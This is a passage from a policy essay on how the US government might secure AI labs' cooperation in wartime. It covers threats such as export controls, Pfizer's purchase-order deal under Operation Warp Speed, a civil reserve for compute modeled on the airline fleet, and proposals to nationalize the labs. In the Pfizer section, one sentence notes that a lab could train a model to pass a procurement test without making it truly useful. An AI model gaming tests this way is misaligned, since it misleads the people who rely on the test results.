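The government could also offer land. In a public comment to the Department of Energy, FDD (2025), a foreign policy think tank, supported the department's plan to let private firms build data centers on several of its campuses. A lease could include a promise to reserve some capacity for the government in an emergency, which would give it a claim on compute without paying for the building.

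Companies that want to build data centers abroad need export licences for the chips. When OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the project depended on the US government letting Nvidia export its best chips there. Since the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the labs have had to think about licences for their models too.

Protection from espionage is harder to value. A lab that tries to keep out a foreign intelligence service has to slow its own researchers with access controls and background checks, while a less careful competitor does not. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes requiring security in exchange for federal help, so that paying for security would not put a firm at a disadvantage. Intelligence agencies can also warn a lab about particular attackers, which no private security company can do as well. Some labs would not want this help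 if it meant excluding their foreign staff from important work.

Rival labs might want to share information about attacks, pool compute for a defense project, or agree to delay a risky kind of research. Competitors that make such agreements risk violating antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act's provisions for voluntary agreements offer some protection.

The labs could also use help with liability. A company whose model helps run air defenses or a power grid could face claims far larger than any insurance it can buy. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets defense agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks. DuPont demanded roughly this protection before it would build Hanford, and a lab with a trillion dollars of shareholders' money at stake might care about it more than DuPont did.

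The labs therefore need much that a government can provide, but the government can also withhold it. One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether a lab that refuses ends up worse off than if the government had never approached it. A site on federal land is an offer, because a lab that declines it can build somewhere else. Taking away a lab's export licence because it turned down military work would punish it for refusing, so Emil Michael's vow to use export controls against uncooperative companies is a threat.

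### Other labs, and the effect of a war

Even a lab that wants nothing from the government cannot easily keep it from getting AI, because the government can go to a competitor. The Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" clause in 2026 largely for this reason.

Competition helps the government most with tasks that several labs do about equally well, such as translation or writing software, and much less when one lab is clearly ahead. In April 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos made senior White House officials want to talk to Anthropic, which they had just blacklisted. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, though it matters little for summarizing reports.

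Competition can also make labs less willing to help, since none wants to lend research compute while its rivals keep theirs. The government could address this by offering them all the same contract, to take effect only once most had signed, so that no lab would fall behind by signing before the others.

Patriotism would probably bring in some labs without any of this, as it helped to bring in DuPont. In a war, businesses that would normally leave a slow AI service might also stay, at least for the first few months, if it was slow because the lab was helping to defend the country.

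The only recent test, the war with Iran, is not encouraging. The war started the day after the government broke with Anthropic, and neither side gave up its main demand. But Iran had no prospect of defeating the United States, and many Americans disagreed about whether to fight at all. Anthropic also wanted to keep working for the military and objected to only two uses. A Chinese attack on American forces would put far more pressure on a reluctant lab, though a lab with many Chinese researchers would have an especially difficult time.

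### When a threat is enough

If a lab refuses a contract, the government can threaten it and then negotiate, rather than accept the refusal or seize the company. The lab then has to compare what it would lose by accepting the contract with its expected loss from refusing, which is the loss if the government carries out the threat multiplied by the chance that it does.

Suppose the government asks Anthropic for a tenth of its compute at cost, which could cost the company about $3 billion a year, and hints that it will otherwise block the company's newest models for three months. If the block would halve Anthropic's sales for that quarter, the company would lose about $8.5 billion. Anthropic should then sign if it thinks the chance of a block is more than about 35 percent. If it expects the block to last six months, a chance of about 18 percent is enough.

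These numbers leave out Anthropic's reasons to be wary of giving in. A company that gives in once may face another demand the next year, and it might win in court if it fights instead, as Anthropic partly did. The controls actually imposed in June lasted under three weeks, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the next quarter. Still, a threat can work even when it is not very likely to be carried out.

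A lab has good reason to take seriously a government threat to block a release, because the government would lose almost nothing by doing it. A threat to seize the company and force its staff to do research is much less believable, because the government would lose an enormous amount by carrying it out and the seizure might not work. The government therefore has more power to stop a lab's business than to direct its research, and it would naturally threaten the business to gain influence over the research.

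A contract signed under threat of compulsion could look like a voluntary one on paper, with a reasonable price and a statement from both sides about shared goals. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the lab had been free to decline. The threat might also damage the cooperation it produced. Bush's contracts relied on researchers telling the government early when an idea was failing, and people who expect punishment tend to withhold bad news.

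### Whether forced research works

There seems to be little systematic evidence on how well people do research under compulsion. The best-known cases come from the Soviet Union, and they are mixed. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev was in prison when he led the design of the Tu-2, one of the better bombers of the Second World War. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space program, worked in the same prison design bureau for a time.

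Forced research did less for the Soviet Union after the war. In October 1946 it brought in more than 2,000 German specialists and their families, who had little say in the move. Helmut Gröttrup's group of rocket engineers did competent design studies on an island northwest of Moscow. But the Soviet authorities did not trust the Germans with the main rocket program and sent them home in the 1950s.

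Tupolev's team shows that frightened people can do excellent engineering, especially if they also want their country to win. Coercing researchers this way would be a terrible model for an AI program, and the United States could not legally do it, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The government would still need people willing to do the research.

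A government could also accept some refusals. It has to compel a lab only if it needs something that only that lab can supply, and it can make that less likely by keeping several suppliers at work. The American vaccine program of 2020 used several suppliers, and its most successful company refused research money.

### Pfizer's purchase order

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The health and defense departments ran it together to get 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. They had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report from Congress's audit agency, describes a portfolio of six vaccines that used different methods to produce immunity, so that the program would not end if one method failed.

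Most of the companies took government money before they had a working vaccine. Michigan Public (2021) lists $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca, $1.6 billion for Novavax, and two awards totaling $955 million for Moderna. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientific adviser, recalled that Pfizer, which was developing its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, did not want "any money upfront." It was willing to take all the financial risk, he said, as long as it could be sure of a market if the vaccine worked.

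Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company wanted to "liberate our scientists" from the bureaucracy of reporting to the government and agreeing with it on how to spend the money, according to the encyclopedia entry *Operation Warp Speed*. Scientists had the same worry in 1940, and the OSRD addressed it by writing loose contracts. Pfizer could afford to avoid the problem by paying for the research itself, though its partner BioNTech accepted up to €375 million from the German government.

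In July the government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose, with an option on 500 million more, according to Pfizer's announcement. BioCentury's *U.S. shows it’s willing to pay more per dose* (2020) called the deal the program's only contract purely for procurement. The government would pay once Pfizer had made the doses and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or authorized them (Landenberger, *Pfizer and Biontech to receive $1.95B*, 2020). The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11, a week before Moderna's.

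This arrangement suited both sides, but it had drawbacks for each. Citeline's *Pfizer's Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed* reports that Bourla later suggested officials had put obstacles in Pfizer's way, or been slow to remove them, because it had not taken their development money. The government, meanwhile, was just another customer. Connecticut Public reported in December 2020 that, according to Pfizer board member Scott Gottlieb, officials had turned down extra doses "multiple times" over the summer and might have missed the chance to get them in the second quarter of 2021. Gottlieb suspected that they were betting on several vaccines succeeding, which was sensible but left them short of Pfizer's.

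Operation Warp Speed also used compulsion, mostly on suppliers. One vaccine plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that normally shipped within a week. By December 2020, according to GAO, officials had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, but they did not order anyone to invent a vaccine. The government also helped with construction, sped up visas for foreign technicians, and asked the military to lend 16 people for quality control.

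Pfizer wanted these ratings too. When it agreed in December 2020 to sell the government another 100 million doses, the government agreed to help it get scarce supplies. In February 2021 the Biden administration gave Pfizer priority for filling pumps and filtration equipment. Pfizer had refused government funding but still needed the government to use its power over other companies, and AI labs waiting for chips or transformers might need the same help.

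When a government gives a vaccine company's orders priority, other customers have to wait. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease because the factory that made it had to give its production slots to COVID-19 vaccines. Priority orders for AI would also delay other customers, possibly including hospitals and power companies that depend on the same data centers.

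*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) discusses how far the differences between the World War II and COVID-19 efforts reflect an American innovation system that had matured since the 1940s. Pfizer is a good example, since it had its own scientists, factories and cash, and the government needed only to make success profitable.

The Pentagon could similarly promise $2 billion for an AI model that runs on a damaged ship without a connection to a data center, payable only if the model passes a set of tests. The lab would choose its own methods and send no progress reports. The price might be high enough to interest a large lab. Pfizer's first order was worth about 17 days of its 2020 sales, and $2 billion is about 11 days of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter pace.

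Such an order would work only if the government could describe success in advance. A vaccine had to pass clinical trials, and the government could count the doses. A test for good military advice is much harder to write, and a lab could train its model to do well on the test without making it very useful at sea. Vaccines also came without usage restrictions. Pfizer had no reason to object to whom the Army vaccinated, whereas a lab might deliver the model the Navy ordered and still refuse to let the Navy use it to choose targets.

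### Airlines that pledge their aircraft

Unlike Pfizer, which made its bargain during the emergency, airlines make theirs years ahead through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program in which they promise aircraft and crews to the military in a crisis. The Defense and Commerce departments created it in December 1951, after the Berlin Airlift showed how useful civilian aircraft could be. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021) notes that the program operates under the allocation power of the Defense Production Act, even though each airline joins by signing a contract. By signing, the airlines in effect agree to let the government compel them.

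An airline that joins gets access to peacetime government business, including military charters, small package deliveries and a program that sells tickets to federal employees. In 2024, the fleet had 27 airlines and 441 aircraft, and its members carried more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo from day to day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024).

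In return, under the terms in force in 2021, an airline in the international part of the program had to commit 40 percent of its suitable aircraft and keep four full crews for each. Once the military calls up an aircraft and assigns a mission, the airline has 24 to 48 hours to get it ready. The airline still operates and maintains the plane, while the military decides where it goes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Military inspectors check each airline before it gets a contract and review it every six months.

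The program has three stages, for regional crises and disaster relief, for a major war, and for national mobilization. The military has activated it only a few times:

| Activation | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, August 1990 to May 1991 | I, then II from January 1991 | 38 aircraft in Stage I, more in Stage II |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | I | Passenger aircraft |
| Evacuation from Afghanistan, August 2021 | I | 18 aircraft from six airlines |

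The airlines "responded promptly" in the Gulf War, according to LMI's *Review of Strategic Mobility Programs*. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1996) reports that the Civil Reserve Air Fleet supplied 62 percent of the Air Force's passenger capacity and 27 percent of its cargo capacity in that war. The government has never activated Stage III of the fleet, so nobody knows how the airlines would behave if a war required most of their large aircraft for a year.

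David Atkinson, who manages the program, told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that activation is "something we try to avoid" because it disrupts the airlines' business. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the military gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for volunteers. Five companies volunteered, and five or six of their freighters landed in Poland each day. The military did the same for Israel in 2023. The power to call up aircraft probably made volunteering more attractive, but the airlines also had a long relationship with the military and expected more business from it.

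Airlines have less reason to promise their aircraft if they cannot count on peacetime government business. In *Issues Regarding the Current and Future Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the Congressional Budget Office found that guaranteed purchases had averaged only about 20 percent of the program's business since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began. The Defense Department expected those purchases to shrink further once fewer troops lived overseas. The program also depends on which aircraft airlines choose to buy. Aviation Week's *USAF* (2026) reports a warning from the Air Force's mobility chief that a shortage of new widebody jets could weaken the program.

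### A civil reserve for compute

Several people have proposed something similar for data centers. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, Maj. Katherine Carroll of the Space Force (2026) suggests treating commercial data centers as a national resource that the military could mobilize in an emergency. SCSP (2026), a technology and national security think tank, wants a Strategic Compute Reserve, with contracts and security checks completed in peacetime. In 2023 the Space Force also drafted plans for a reserve of commercial space services modeled on the airlines' program.

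The idea of a federal computing reserve predates the current rush to build AI data centers. In 2020, technology companies, universities and national laboratories donated supercomputer time to COVID-19 research. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version for national crises. Donations worked well for a few dozen research projects, but a war could require far more computing time than companies would donate.

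A reserve for AI might work like this:

| Term | Airlines | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A share of suitable aircraft, with crews | A share of chips, with cleared staff to run them |
| Peacetime reward | Military cargo and federal travel | Government cloud contracts, power connections or sites on federal land |
| Call-up | 24 to 48 hours | A few days, if the site already has security approval |
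| Control | The airline flies and the military assigns missions | The company runs the machines and the military chooses the jobs |

The payment could be fairly modest. Suppose the government paid the commercial price for any compute it used, and the company expected to lose another $2 billion because some delayed customers would never return. If there were a one in ten chance of a call-up each year, an annual fee of $200 million would cover that loss on average. That is also the most the Pentagon offered any one lab in 2025. A cautious company would want more, since it might face two emergencies in a row.

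Research compute would be especially suitable for lending to the military. A lab can save a half-trained model and resume training later, losing time but not necessarily customers, whereas an airline that gives up a plane has to cancel flights.

Security is a bigger obstacle. The military runs classified work in separate buildings staffed by US citizens, and commercial data centers may employ foreigners. Carroll would rely on software to keep classified jobs separate from other work, as Google already does for some sensitive, unclassified government data. She acknowledges that these controls are not foolproof but thinks the risk could be worth taking in a crisis. An enemy would also know the controls are not foolproof and would have years before the war to look for weaknesses in the software.

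Security requirements left the military short of machines for secret work, though the country had plenty of others. According to SCSP, daily use of the Maven targeting system rose by 4,425 percent in the first 38 days of the American campaign against Iran, to a peak of 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That implies a starting level of about 440 million a day. OpenAI said in October 2025 that outside developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its service. At that rate, the service would have handled Maven's busiest day in less than four minutes.

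Airlines also do not sell anything equivalent to a model. The cloud companies own most of the chips and would be the obvious members of a compute reserve, but the labs would have to promise their models too. Usage restrictions would be the hardest term to agree on. Civil Reserve aircraft stay out of high-risk areas, and airlines do not restrict what their passengers do after landing, whereas a model may be used in the fighting itself. The argument over these restrictions took place the day before the war with Iran, and it would be better to have it several years before a war.

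OpenAI prefers a different solution. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for a dedicated supply of compute "available under government control" and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI would benefit from this plan because it would not have to interrupt its own business, and the government would have more machines on which to run OpenAI's models. Lehane gives the example of Los Alamos, which could start using an OpenAI model quickly because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

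Carroll argues against stockpiling chips because they could sit idle between crises and buying them could raise prices for everyone else. Another weakness in the comparison with oil is that chips become outdated within a few years, while oil keeps for decades. The government could avoid some of the waste by letting scientists use the machines in peacetime. It probably needs some compute of its own for the first weeks of a war and a reserve contract for anything longer.

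### Proposals to take over the labs

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take the AI companies without paying their owners, rather than bargain with them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, sees the seizure as a question of sovereignty, and describes the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory". Neither the act nor the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take the companies without compensation, so a president could not lawfully carry out the plan alone.

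Ackerman's point about sovereignty is stronger than the legal plan. The United States does not let companies own nuclear weapons, however well they behave. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also gave the government ownership of all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Someone who believes AI models are comparably dangerous has a reasonable case for public ownership. But unlike enriched uranium, a lab loses much of its value if the people who built it leave or won't cooperate.

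Others want public ownership mainly because of jobs and money. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies and favors going further. It argues that if the executives are right that their products will destroy many people's livelihoods, they can hardly complain about partial nationalization. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, replies that employers want AI to make labor cheaper, and that a new owner would not change this. In a war, a government that owned half of a lab for the dividends would still have to decide how much of the lab's compute to take away from paying customers.

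In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would have the government wait until a lab fails financially before taking it over. A failing lab would be cheap and its staff might welcome a rescue, which would remove two of the main problems with a takeover. Anthropic looks far from failure after its share sale in November. OpenAI looks closer because its sales are slowing, though that alone does not mean it is failing.

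Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as soft nationalization and thinks officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalization and called Senator Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026).

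Thierer's case for competition applies fairly well to a war. The government could replace Anthropic in 2026 because it had other labs to choose from, and it would lose that advantage if it merged them or favored one it partly owned. His alternatives, broad taxes and general regulations, are less helpful here. They could deal with lost jobs or unsafe products but would not get the Navy a model it needs by June.

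Rozenshtein thinks Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should decide what the military may do with AI. He argues that if the law had already contained rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and the government would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. This seems right about the 2026 dispute, since Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because the law had fallen behind. Legislation would also give every lab the same terms, so none could win business by accepting looser ones.

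But Congress might write rules that a lab finds too permissive, and the lab could still refuse. During a war, Congress might also loosen the rules quickly. Rozenshtein's proposal would make refusals rarer and easier to defend or criticize, because people could compare a company's demands with a public standard. It would not settle what the government should do if a company still refused.

Some forecasters expect the government to consolidate the industry whatever the companies want. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain in a race with China. In one of its two endings, the government uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

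The law may not permit this, and the scenario includes little about how the five companies' lawyers or researchers would react. It also depends on the assumption that a single race to superintelligence matters more than anything else the military might want from AI. A government that accepted this assumption would have a reason to concentrate compute. The OSRD, with its dozens of separate projects, never had a similar reason to concentrate its resources.

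The scenario differs from the simple argument about refusal because OpenBrain already works closely with the government and gains from the takeover, while the compulsion falls on its competitors. A real government could likewise sign a generous contract with its preferred lab and use its powers to get that lab more chips. The labs that lost their compute might have been willing to sign a contract too.
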